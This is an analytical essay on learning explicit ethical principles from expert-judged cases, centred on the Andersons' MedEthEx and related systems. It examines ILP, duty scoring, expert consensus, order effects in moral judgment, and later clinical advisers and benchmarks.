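# Inducing explicit ethical principles from expert-judged cases

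## What it means to learn a principle from judged cases

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make the behaviour of machines ethically acceptable. In one approach, ethicists judge a set of cases, and a learning program then searches for a general rule that leads to the same verdicts. This step from verdicts to a rule is called principle induction. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built the best-known systems of this kind. Unlike most machine learning programs, theirs produce a rule that a person can read.

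*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a case used to train MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on this type of dilemma. A competent adult has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses the drug because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medication. The paper concludes that the healthcare worker should accept his refusal as final rather than try once more to change his mind. The man will likely die, but the decision is fully his own and concerns his own body, so the worker has to respect it even while disagreeing with it.

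*How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, a 2009 magazine article by Anderson and Anderson, describes a milder version. The patient has the same religious reason and understands what he is refusing, but the complications the antibiotic would prevent are unlikely to be severe. The verdict is again "accept".

Many rules fit these two verdicts, including "always accept a refusal", "accept any refusal on religious grounds", and "accept a refusal whenever the patient has understood the situation and chosen freely, whatever harm follows". These rules give different advice when a patient refuses treatment out of panic or because of a false rumour about the drug. Anyone who wants to learn a rule from such cases therefore has to work out which facts made the verdicts right, and how to weigh those facts against each other in cases that nobody has judged yet.

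### Top-down, bottom-up, and the opacity charge

The two obvious starting points for building moral machines are usually called top-down and bottom-up. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) includes both terms in its title, along with hybrids that fall between them.

In a top-down approach, a designer picks an ethical theory, writes it into the software and has the machine apply it to each situation. Utilibot, for example, is a proposed household robot that would choose whatever maximises human well-being. But moral theories make poor specifications. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, point out that the principles philosophers propose often lead to incompatible actions, or give no guidance at all. Some also cannot be computed effectively, because the consequences of any action are endless. Even without these problems, the designer would still have to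 choose one theory, and philosophers have not agreed on any.

In a bottom-up approach, the designer lets a system develop moral competence without giving it an ethical theory, so the designer doesn't have to settle the dispute between Kant and the utilitarians first. Marcello Guarini, for example, trained an artificial neural network on specific moral judgements. Wallach (2007) lists evolution, developmental psychology, theories of learning, and the engineering practice of adjusting a system until it does what one wants as inspirations for the approach. But the result depends heavily on the training examples, and Allen and colleagues note that moral development is not very reliable even in children.

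The most important objection here, the opacity charge, is that a system that learned its moral judgements cannot show what it learned or by what principle it decides. The objection has two parts that are easily confused.

*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, a philosophical paper on how to combine the two approaches, argues that learned systems are so hard to understand that their own programmers can neither predict their behaviour nor step in to change it. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that even if someone could verify that a machine behaves ethically, that would not justify trusting it unless it could also explain its decisions.

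The other part is whether the system has learned a principle at all. Ordinary supervised learning finds correlations in data, and a correlation that reproduces ethicists' verdicts need not amount to a principle. Even a perfectly transparent system could lack one. For example, a program could store a hundred judged cases in a table and look up the answers. Anyone could read the table, but it would contain no principle. Conversely, a neural network might learn something quite principled but encode it in numbers that nobody can interpret.

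How serious it is for a machine to lack a principle depends on a dispute in moral philosophy. Jonathan Dancy, the main defender of moral particularism, holds that moral thought does not need a supply of principles, because no general principle captures all the ways in which morally relevant factors interact. If he is right, the lack of a principle is no more a defect in a machine than in a wise person. Anderson and Anderson (2007) argue instead, in *Machine Ethics*, that machines need to represent ethical principles explicitly.

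### Ross's duties, and what he left out

To learn a rule about cases, a program needs terms in which to describe them. The Andersons took theirs from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose book *The Right and the Good* appeared in 1930. Ross denied that morality comes down to one absolute principle. He proposed several prima facie duties, which are obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. His list, which he regarded as open to change, has seven entries. In the wording of Anderson and colleagues they come to roughly this:

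- fidelity: keep promises and agreements you entered into voluntarily
- reparation: make up for wrongs you have done
- gratitude: return favours
- justice: treat people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and their rights
- beneficence: bring about as much good as you can
- nonmaleficence: cause as little harm as you can
- self-improvement: develop your own talents and abilities

Ross treated beneficence and nonmaleficence as separate duties and counted the duty not to harm as the stronger. This fits the common intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. A utilitarian instead adds good and harm into one total, so enough good to some people can justify a killing.

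Duties are hard to apply when they conflict. Anderson and Anderson give an example in which you have promised to clear your elderly parents' gutters today, but as you are leaving, a friend whose car has broken down calls to ask for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity is a reason to clear the gutters, gratitude is a reason to help the friend, and beneficence is a reason to do both. Ross's only advice is to use your intuition about which duty should take priority. The Andersons observe that this is useless to a machine and not much better for people, who may have no intuition, different intuitions, or one that happens to suit their own interests.

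Anderson and colleagues want a theory of right action to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with expert intuition. They think that Ross's theory can fail on all four counts without a procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. The charge of inconsistency looks overstated. Two prima facie duties that favour different actions do not contradict each other, since neither is a final verdict. But the theory is incomplete, because in the gutter case it lists the considerations without determining which action is right.

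For MedEthEx the team switched to a shorter list made for medicine, the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Three of them are Ross's beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The fourth is respect for autonomy, which reflects a shift away from the paternalistic doctor towards a patient with a more active role. On this view, a decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the medical situation and what will probably happen without treatment. The decision must also be free enough of outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain, the effects of drugs, irrational fears, or values that will probably change over time. It matters that the antibiotic patient's beliefs are *long-standing* because a decision based on values that will probably change may not be fully autonomous.

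MedEthEx uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, leaving out justice. Like Ross, Beauchamp and Childress give no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties, but their field is narrower and ethicists agree more often in it. The Andersons proposed learning a procedure from that agreement. If ethicists agree on what to do in enough particular conflicts, their judgments must reflect some way of balancing the duties, and a program might be able to extract it. Whether a list of duties is the right starting point is a separate, contested question.

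### What inductive logic programming takes in and puts out

The Andersons do this with inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that outputs a set of logical rules. The user supplies positive examples, which are true instances of some relation, and negative examples, which are false ones. The user also supplies background knowledge, the facts from which the program may build a rule. The program then searches for a rule that is complete, covering every positive example, and consistent, covering no negative one.

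Suppose the relation to learn is "grandparent of", and the background facts are that Ann is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Cal and Dee. The positive examples are the pairs Ann–Cal and Ann–Dee. The negative examples are Ann–Bob, Bob–Cal and Cal–Ann. One candidate rule is "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of somebody". It covers both positive pairs, but it also covers Ann–Bob and Bob–Cal, so it is not consistent. A better candidate is "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Z". It covers both positive pairs and none of the negative ones, and it also applies to families outside the examples.

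A definition sometimes needs several alternative conditions. If the background facts recorded only mothers and fathers, a full definition of "grandparent" would need four, joined by "or": mother's mother, mother's father, father's mother, and father's father. Each alternative is called a clause, and the rules that the Andersons' systems learn are also clauses joined by "or".

If the background facts instead contain only ages (Ann is 70, Bob 45, Cal 15 and Dee 12), the program might return "X is a grandparent of Z if X is more than fifty years older than Z". This rule is complete and consistent on the five examples, but it is wrong, because it would also count an elderly neighbour as a grandparent. ILP can only build rules from the terms it is given, and a perfect fit to the examples does not guarantee that those terms were the right ones.

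In the moral application, the relation is "is ethically preferable to", which holds between two actions. Accepting the religious patient's refusal is preferable to trying again, so that ordered pair is a positive example and its reverse is a negative one. The program describes each action by its scores on the duties and searches for combinations of scores that determine which action is preferable.

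Anderson and colleagues chose ILP over simpler methods partly because nobody knew in advance what form the relationships between duties take, for instance whether they are transitive (if one duty outranks a second and the second outranks a third, does the first outrank the third?). They thought that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the weights was too crude to capture such relationships. Another reason was that logical rules can be checked automatically for consistency across all the cases. Dyoub and colleagues add that ILP can learn from few examples, which matters a good deal because agreed verdicts on moral dilemmas are scarce.

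### From JEREMY to GenEth

The Andersons' first program, JEREMY, which they had presented by 2005, is a top-down system that applies Jeremy Bentham's hedonistic utilitarianism rather than learning from cases. On that theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, with everyone affected counting equally. For each action and each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, on a five-step scale from 2 to −2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and returns the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

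An ideal version of such a program might even follow the theory better than people do, as Anderson and colleagues remark, because it would calculate strictly and impartially. The problem is the theory itself. Suppose the choice is whether to kill one person to save five, and every death is entered as −2 and every rescue as 2, all at a likelihood of 0.8. Killing scores −1.6 for the victim and 1.6 for each of the five, which makes 6.4 in total. Refraining scores −6.4, so JEREMY returns "kill". Most ethicists would reject this answer, even though the program is transparent, with a one-sentence principle and sums that are easy to check.

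The same group next built W.D., which uses ILP and follows Ross's duties instead of a single principle. MedEthEx came soon after, with the shorter list of medical duties. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe its aim as abstracting decision principles from cases in one type of dilemma and applying them to similar and new cases. In English, the rule it learned is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm to the patient or a large loss of benefit.

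Dyoub and colleagues write that MedEthEx assigns each duty a weight and picks the action with the greatest weighted sum. This contradicts its developers' 2006 account, in which they rejected fixed weights and printed a rule made of clauses, each setting minimum values for the duties. The difference matters for the charge that the system is opaque, because a reader can take a clause as a reason much more easily than a table of weights.

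EthEl, from 2007, applied the MedEthEx rule to the care of elderly people. It determines when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to contact a supervisor, which replaces the "try again" option in the original dilemma. MedEthEx only gave advice and left the decision to a person. Users of GenEth, a later system, have codified principles in several areas where autonomous machines operate, and even its list of morally relevant features can grow during training.

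All the learning systems in this series are based on the proposal that a system should learn from cases but express what it learns in symbolic form. The Andersons specify the duties themselves and use judged cases to determine the balance between them, so the systems are hybrids of top-down and bottom-up methods. If the proposal works, it produces a principle people can read, rather than an opaque set of numbers, without requiring them to choose a complete moral theory in advance.

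At least for MedEthEx, it is easy to see what the program learned, because Anderson and colleagues printed all four of its clauses. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* extends the opacity complaint to the Andersons' work on the ground that the parameters ordering the duties are unknown, which is incorrect for MedEthEx. It is harder to tell whether those clauses express a moral principle or just happen to fit the verdicts. The fifty-year rule about grandparents was short, readable, and correct on every example that went into it. A learned moral rule could also fit its examples by coincidence, and the first places to check for this are the cases and the people who judged them.

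## Choosing the cases and the experts who judge them

Before anyone judges a case, the system's builders choose one type of dilemma with two possible actions. In MedEthEx, a patient has refused a treatment, and the health worker can accept the refusal or try again. GenEth lets its users choose the dilemma, but they must name exactly two actions. One example in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. The car can take control or leave the driver in charge.

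Because there are only two actions, every verdict is a comparison, which is the form that the Andersons' learning method needs. The method also needs cases of the dilemma on which ethicists agree. MedEthEx learned from four, the first being the religious patient who refuses an antibiotic. In the second, a patient refuses a drug that could only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The verdict is to accept his refusal, since so little good is at stake. In the third, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. In the fourth, a patient refuses simple, safe surgery on a large noncancerous growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life, and his doctor thinks that he refuses out of depression. The verdict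 in both of these cases is to try again.

A doctor who suspects depression might prefer to treat it first and come back to the surgery later. MedEthEx cannot learn to recommend this, because it is not one of the two actions.

Anderson and colleagues based the verdicts on the intuitions of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose book *Deciding for Others* (1989) is about the ethics of surrogate decision making, and of their own project's ethicist, Susan Anderson. They write that her views "reflect a general consensus", but don't report how many other ethicists they asked or whether anyone dissented. The evidence for a consensus is therefore one book and one member of the team, though the four verdicts do look like ones that most bioethicists would accept.

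### The consensus argument

Anderson and Anderson don't deny that ethicists disagree about a great deal, but they argue that ethicists still agree on many particular cases, both about which features matter and about what to do. They also expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. Where ethicists do disagree, the Andersons say, machines should not be making the decision.

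They give no argument for the claim about machines, but it has some plausibility. Many moral disputes between people are about what someone may do for their own sake, or owes to family and friends. A robot that reminds people to take their medication has no parents to look after and owes nobody a favour, so those disputes don't arise for it. But machines raise other disputes, such as when a car may overrule its driver. One verdict in the driving example is that the car should not take control from a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. An ethicist could reasonably object that the speeding endangers pedestrians along the route.

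To test the learned rules, Anderson and Anderson put questions from four areas to five ethicists, one of whom was the project's own. The ethicists disagreed with the system's answers most often on MedEthEx's dilemma about refused treatment, and less often on medication reminders, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Anderson and Anderson take this as a good sign, because the other three areas are better suited to autonomous machines. Five people are too few to show much, but the result slightly supports their view. It fits less well with the choice of medicine for MedEthEx, which its developers made partly because they thought ethicists agreed more there.

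The advice to keep machines out of disputed matters is hard to follow. An advisory program can hand a difficult case back to its user, which is one reason why Anderson and colleagues started with advisors. A car can't do this when it has to decide whether to take control. If it doesn't decide, the driver keeps control, which is one of the two disputed actions. Anderson and Anderson hold that even some very basic system choices have an ethical side. For example, staying fully awake instead of going to sleep uses more energy and shortens the machine's life. If that counts as an ethical choice, a machine can hardly avoid making ethical choices.

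Restricting the system to matters on which experts agree also limits what it can help with. MedEthEx lacks a duty of justice, so it can't help a hospital decide which of two patients gets a scarce drug. Anderson and colleagues wanted to add this duty later and see how far bioethicists agree about it, since ethicists in other fields disagree about it.

A more serious problem is that the rule still covers contested cases that were left out of the training set. The Andersons look for a rule as general as the examples allow, so it also gives answers in cases that nobody has judged. Suppose the growth on the patient's face were smaller, and removing it would improve his life only somewhat. Ethicists could well disagree about whether the doctor should try again. MedEthEx returns "accept", because the loss of benefit is too small for its rule to recommend another try, and the output doesn't mark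 the case as disputed.

Close cases like this one are also the most informative. If ethicists agree that a large benefit justifies another try and a tiny one does not, the verdict must change somewhere in between. Their agreement doesn't establish where, but the program still has to choose a threshold.

Anderson and Anderson make two suggestions that might help when ethicists disagree. One is to use GenEth to find out whether the ethicists see different features in the case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently. They also mention the possibility of attaching a probability to each clause of the rule, based on how large a majority agreed on the cases behind it. A system could then learn from contested cases without treating them as settled.

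Even full agreement among experts may be weaker evidence than it seems. A panel of medical experts from before the shift towards patient autonomy might have agreed just as firmly that a doctor should keep pressing a patient who refuses a life-saving drug. If five ethicists learned their subject from the same textbooks, their matching verdicts are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and adding more ethicists with the same training would not fix this.

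### Do experts give stable verdicts?

The same ethicist may also judge a case differently depending on what she has just read. Experimental philosophers found effects like this in laypeople. Defenders of the use of intuitions in philosophy replied that trained philosophers might be less easily swayed. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested how the order of hypothetical cases affects the judgments of professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They presented the cases in pairs and varied the order. One pair was Switch and Push, from the trolley problem. In Switch, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save the five only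 by pushing a heavy man into its path. Other pairs contrasted harmful acts with harmful omissions, or identical conduct with lucky and unlucky results, such as drunk driving that does or doesn't kill someone. Order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

With the trolley pair, people who saw Push first tended to judge flipping the switch about as bad as pushing the man. Among people who saw Switch first, only about half rated the two actions the same. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that the order of the cases also affected which principles people endorsed. After the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. This is the standard explanation of why Switch might be acceptable and Push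 not. Among philosophers, 62% of those who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of two pairs of cases favoured the same answer, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Among respondents with a PhD and a specialisation or competence in ethics, it was 62% against 29%.

Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers make a judgment under the influence of factors like the order of the cases, then pick a principle to fit it. One of his readers, Jeremy Pierce, objected that this makes the proper method of ethics look like a fallacy, since particularists think we *should* find our principles by looking at our judgments about cases. The objection is relevant here because principle induction also derives principles from judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found afterwards can still be true and well defended, but he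 worried that factors the philosophers themselves would reject influence the underlying judgments. An ILP program has no protection against this, since it takes the verdicts as given.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone saw Switch and either Push or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of the case. This raised the median time spent on the first case from 49 to 98 seconds.

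None of this reduced the effect. Across all participants, the average rating of Switch moved from slightly good (3.2) when it came first to slightly bad (4.2) when it came second. The shift was no smaller for philosophers than for others, even for philosophers who said they had expertise or a stable opinion on these cases. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That gap was larger than among the other philosophers, but not to a statistically significant degree.

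Wording also affected philosophers' judgments. Participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a disaster scenario. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would die, but 32% did when equivalent options gave the number who would be saved. One proposed defence of these choices is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the choices rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because experts should know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

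One result from 2012, that order affects which principles philosophers endorse, did not hold up. In the new study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, which is no real difference. So the evidence that order changes verdicts is much stronger than the evidence that it changes principles. Philosophers show other biases too. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether they or someone else was acting in the scenario, about as much as other people's did, but in a different direction.

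This may be less of a problem for someone collecting verdicts for a learning program, since people disagree about trolley cases and the Andersons would leave them out. The ratings for Push also changed by only 0.3 points, against a full point for Switch, and a verdict like the one about the antibiotic is probably more like Push. But verdicts near the boundary, which determine where the rule draws its lines, may be more like Switch. GenEth also takes in cases one at a time, in a dialogue with an ethicist, so the ethicist judges every case after the first having already considered others. An easy precaution would be to give several ethicists the cases in different orders and drop any case whose verdict depends on the order. Neither Anderson and colleagues nor Anderson and Anderson report doing this.

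Philosophical training seems to improve other skills. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than other people on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments. Philosophers may be more reliable about the reasons in a case than about the verdict.

### Larger collections of judgments

*MOREBENCH* (2025) tests how language models reason about moral dilemmas. Its 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote grading criteria for 1,000 scenarios. The scenarios range from whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. The criteria include considerations that a good answer should mention, and each is weighted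 from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The experts contributed reasons and did not have to agree on what to do, because *MOREBENCH* assumes that a dilemma can have several defensible answers.

They checked this by having experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour either side. It is less clear how far the experts agree about the criteria, because a second expert reviewed and could edit each set but did not write an independent one. The larger number of experts also doesn't remove the worry about shared training, since 83% of them came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

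These criteria could suggest which features of a case to score in the Andersons' method. But they can't replace the verdicts, because a case without a preferred action provides no positive example.

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, kept the verdicts but asked laypeople for them. Their system, COMETH, learns how context changes people's judgment of an action. They wrote 300 short scenarios, partly with the help of GPT-4, with 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. They deliberately started from ambiguous dilemmas, the kind that the Andersons avoid. Each of the 101 participants judged 50 scenarios in random order, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support". Most were Spanish or French. (The paper counts 48 women in one place and 36 in another, so the details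 of the sample need some caution.)

This comes to about 17 verdicts per scenario. In one, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of the participants supported him, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him, which matches ten, four and three people out of 17. Anyone using this case in the Andersons' way would have to decide whether ten out of 17 counts as agreement. Morlat and colleagues keep all three shares and group together scenarios with similar splits, although they measure COMETH's success against the majority answer. They told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, so a rule learned from these judgments would describe what 101 people blame and support. It would take a further argument to show that a machine ought to follow that rule.

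## Scoring a case by duties, and the moral choices this hides

MedEthEx can't read the story of the man who refuses an antibiotic. It needs a row of numbers for each of the two actions, one number per duty, and a person has to supply them. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means that it violates it. Anderson and colleagues gave each number a specific meaning for the dilemma about refused treatment:

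| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | probably prevents severe harm | probably makes the patient's life much better | worker follows the patient's wishes and thinks the decision fully autonomous |
| +1 | probably prevents some harm | probably makes it somewhat better | worker follows the patient's wishes but thinks the decision not fully autonomous |
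| 0 | neither causes nor prevents harm | neither action makes it better | (never applies) |
| −1 | probably causes some avoidable harm | the other action would have made it somewhat better | worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | probably causes severe avoidable harm | the other action would have made it much better | (never applies) |

Every refusal involves the patient's autonomy, so its score is never 0. A −2 would mean forcing the treatment on him, which is not one of the two actions.

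If the health worker accepts the refusal of the antibiotic, the man will probably die, so accepting gets −2 for both nonmaleficence and beneficence. It gets +2 for autonomy because the worker thinks the man's decision is fully autonomous. Trying again gets +2 for nonmaleficence, +2 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy. The program then subtracts these scores from those of accepting, the preferred action, to get the duty differentials, which are −4, −4 and +3.

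These are the scores for all four training cases, in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy:

| Case | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic, religious refusal | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2. Relief of virus symptoms, false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3. Chemotherapy, denial | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again | (2, 2, −2) |
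| 4. Facial surgery, depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again | (0, 4, −2) |

A positive differential means that the duty favours the right action. In case 1, the right action is the one autonomy favours, although the other two duties favour the alternative as strongly as the scale allows. In the reversed, negative cases, every sign flips.

Trying again prevents exactly the harm that accepting the refusal allows, so one judgment about harm determines both nonmaleficence scores. The same is true of beneficence. The scorer therefore decides only three things about a story: whether the harm at stake is nil, moderate or severe, whether the benefit is nil, moderate or large, and whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. Every refusal of treatment has to fit into one of the resulting 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases.

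### What the scales settle in advance

Choosing which duties to score is the most obvious moral decision here. MedEthEx leaves out justice, as well as Ross's duty of fidelity and anything else about honesty. A doctor who tries again to change a patient's mind gets −1 for autonomy whether he patiently explains the evidence or exaggerates the danger, and no other score reflects the difference.

The number of grades matters too. "Some harm" has to cover everything from a bad week to, in the chemotherapy case, dying a few months early. Each grade also combines how intense the harm is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects, which Anderson and colleagues describe as an initial simplification. The scorer therefore has to decide how a day of agony compares with years of mild pain. This is much like weighing duties, but it happens before any learning, and the rule doesn't show how it was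 done.

A less obvious moral choice is how to score harm that nobody inflicts. In the antibiotic case, an infection kills the man, and the health worker only respects his refusal of treatment. Yet accepting that refusal gets the lowest possible score for nonmaleficence, as if the worker had caused the death. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and some of them would say that accepting a competent refusal doesn't violate nonmaleficence at all.

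In the chemotherapy case, Anderson and colleagues count the loss of the same few months under two duties. They describe dying sooner as a harm and missing out on a somewhat longer life as a violation of beneficence. In the surgery case, the patient's isolation and depression could easily count as harm that surgery would prevent, but the score for nonmaleficence is 0, and only the beneficence score reflects them.

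For autonomy, the scorer decides only whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous, a single yes or no that combines understanding, freedom from outside pressure and freedom from inner constraints. The patients who refuse because of a rumour, denial or depression therefore get the same score, although a doctor might correct a rumour in a minute and need months to treat depression. The score also depends on what the health worker believes about the patient, so two workers can score the same refusal differently. Trying again always gets −1 for autonomy, whether the patient has calmly explained his reasons twice or misheard the name of the drug.

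### How one grade changes the training set

Suppose a second ethicist agrees that the doctor in case 4 should try again, but thinks the surgery would make the patient's life only somewhat better. Trying again now scores 0, +1 and −1, and accepting scores 0, −1 and +1. These are the same scores as in case 2.

The verdicts are opposite, however. Case 4 is now a positive case with differentials (0, 2, −2). Case 2 has (0, −2, 2), so its reverse, (0, 2, −2), is a negative case. A complete and consistent rule would have to both cover and exclude (0, 2, −2), so no such rule can be built from these differentials. The two ethicists agree about what the doctor should do and differ by one grade on one duty.

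Case 3 has the same problem if the scorer counts the lost months only once, as lost benefit. The nonmaleficence scores then fall to 0, and the differentials are again (0, 2, −2). Someone who thinks that nonmaleficence covers only the harm one inflicts would get the same differentials. With the other scores unchanged, the training set is consistent only because Anderson and colleagues count harm that the doctor merely allows, and count the shorter life twice.

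An ethicist who notices the contradiction can change a score, change a verdict, or look for a difference between the cases that isn't covered by the three duties. For cases 2 and 4 the difference is easy to find, since the virus goes away by itself and the growth does not. GenEth can then add a new feature.

Other scoring choices cause no contradiction, so nobody is likely to notice them. If the scorer counts the surgery patient's isolation and depression as some harm that the operation would prevent, case 4 becomes (2, 4, −2). The training set is still consistent, but it no longer contains a case in which lost benefit alone justifies another try, so the program could learn a different rule.

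In training, MedEthEx also asks the same expert for the duty scores and then for the right action, so the scores may not be independent of the verdict. An ethicist who already feels that the doctor should try again may grade the benefit as large for that reason. The score would then follow from the verdict, although the learned rule uses it as the reason for the verdict.

### Helping users assign the scores

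Once the system is trained, health workers have to score their own cases, and two nurses who score the benefit of the same surgery one grade apart can get opposite advice.

MedEthEx therefore asks users questions about the case, rather than for numbers, and works out the scores from their answers. Anderson and colleagues call this a knowledge-based interface. Each duty has its own finite-state automaton, in effect a flowchart, in which the answer to one question determines the next. Each path ends in either a score or a request for more information. For autonomy, the first question might be whether the patient can describe what will happen without the treatment. "No" could lead to "not fully autonomous", "yes" to a question about pressure from relatives, and "I don't know" to a request to find out.

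This should make scores more uniform, and the requests for more information stop users from guessing. But ethicists supply the questions, and so decide where "somewhat better" ends and "much better" begins. Some questions also leave the difficult judgment to the user, such as whether a patient's fear is irrational. The expert, meanwhile, scores the training cases by direct estimate. If the flowchart's cutoffs differ slightly from the expert's, users may get bad advice from a rule that fits its training cases perfectly. Anderson and colleagues don't report checking whether different users reach the same scores, or whether users' scores match the expert's.

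### METHAD's twenty inputs

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a later prototype adviser for many kinds of clinical dilemma, including abortion, futile treatment and consent in minors. Like MedEthEx, it starts from Beauchamp and Childress's principles, but its inputs are very different. It asks for twenty parameters per case and combines them using learned weights. The team wanted few enough questions that busy staff would answer them, but enough to avoid generic advice.

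For beneficence, the user of METHAD enters how much the treatment would extend the patient's life, how much it would improve its quality, and how likely each effect is. MedEthEx has no separate input for likelihood. METHAD's user also enters how the patient would fare without the treatment, because an extra month matters more to some patients than to others. A slider records whether the patient prefers a longer life or a better one. The questions on nonmaleficence cover possible losses in the same way, along with the patient's willingness to take the risk.

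Quality of life is especially difficult to score. Several standard questionnaires exist, but they suit different illnesses, so Meier and colleagues let the user choose one. They also point out that people who have never had a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. A similar bias could affect MedEthEx's surgery case, where the doctor thinks that an operation would transform the patient's life. The bias would raise the benefit from "somewhat" to "much", the only grade that keeps the training set consistent.

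For autonomy, METHAD rates decision-making capacity on a four-step scale from "not capable" to "fully capable". Capacity means being able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate the consequences and reason about the options. If the patient's capacity is impaired, METHAD rates how well any advance directive fits the situation, or how well a surrogate knows what the patient would want. If nobody knows what the patient would want, the recommendation should depend only on beneficence and nonmaleficence.

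Capacity differs from full autonomy in the Andersons' sense. The patient who believed the rumour is probably able to do all four things, so a METHAD user would probably rate him as fully capable, but MedEthEx scores his refusal as less than fully autonomous. Both systems are meant to measure respect for autonomy, a principle drawn from the same book.

Meier and colleagues left out justice because people disagree about what a just distribution of medical resources is. Libertarian, communitarian, egalitarian and utilitarian theories define it differently, and national health systems favour different theories. Any way of scoring justice would have favoured some theories over others, so METHAD's users must decide for themselves whether a treatment costs too much. But leaving justice out isn't neutral either, because the advice then doesn't account for other patients who need the same bed.

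Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, a commentary on METHAD, suggest that the missing fairness considerations may bias it towards intervention. They also object that METHAD effectively counts outcomes twice. This seems to me to fit MedEthEx's chemotherapy case better, because METHAD's questions cover gains under beneficence and losses under nonmaleficence, though two of its three principles are about outcomes. Finally, they object that the inputs are subjective, so the advice will vary with whoever enters them.

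### How much scorers disagree

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built a set of 50 clinical dilemmas called ValuePrism, each with two possible recommendations. Each recommendation is tagged as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral towards (0) each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, including justice. Subtracting one recommendation's tags from the other's gives a difference between −2 and 2 for each principle. This is the Andersons' method with fewer grades and one more duty.

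Eight physicians then tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, two or three to a case. On average, two physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.527. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other did not. In the rest, they disagreed about whether a recommendation promoted or violated a principle. Most disagreements were therefore by one grade, and a one-grade difference was enough to make MedEthEx's training set contradictory.

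Chandak and colleagues used the tags to estimate how much weight 12 language models gave to each principle, based on the recommendations the models chose. When they replaced the original tags with the physicians' new ones and kept the models' choices fixed, the top principle stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four principles for only 2. The order of the models by their distance from a panel of physicians changed much less. But the ranking of principles is closer to what principle induction is meant to produce than the order of the models is.

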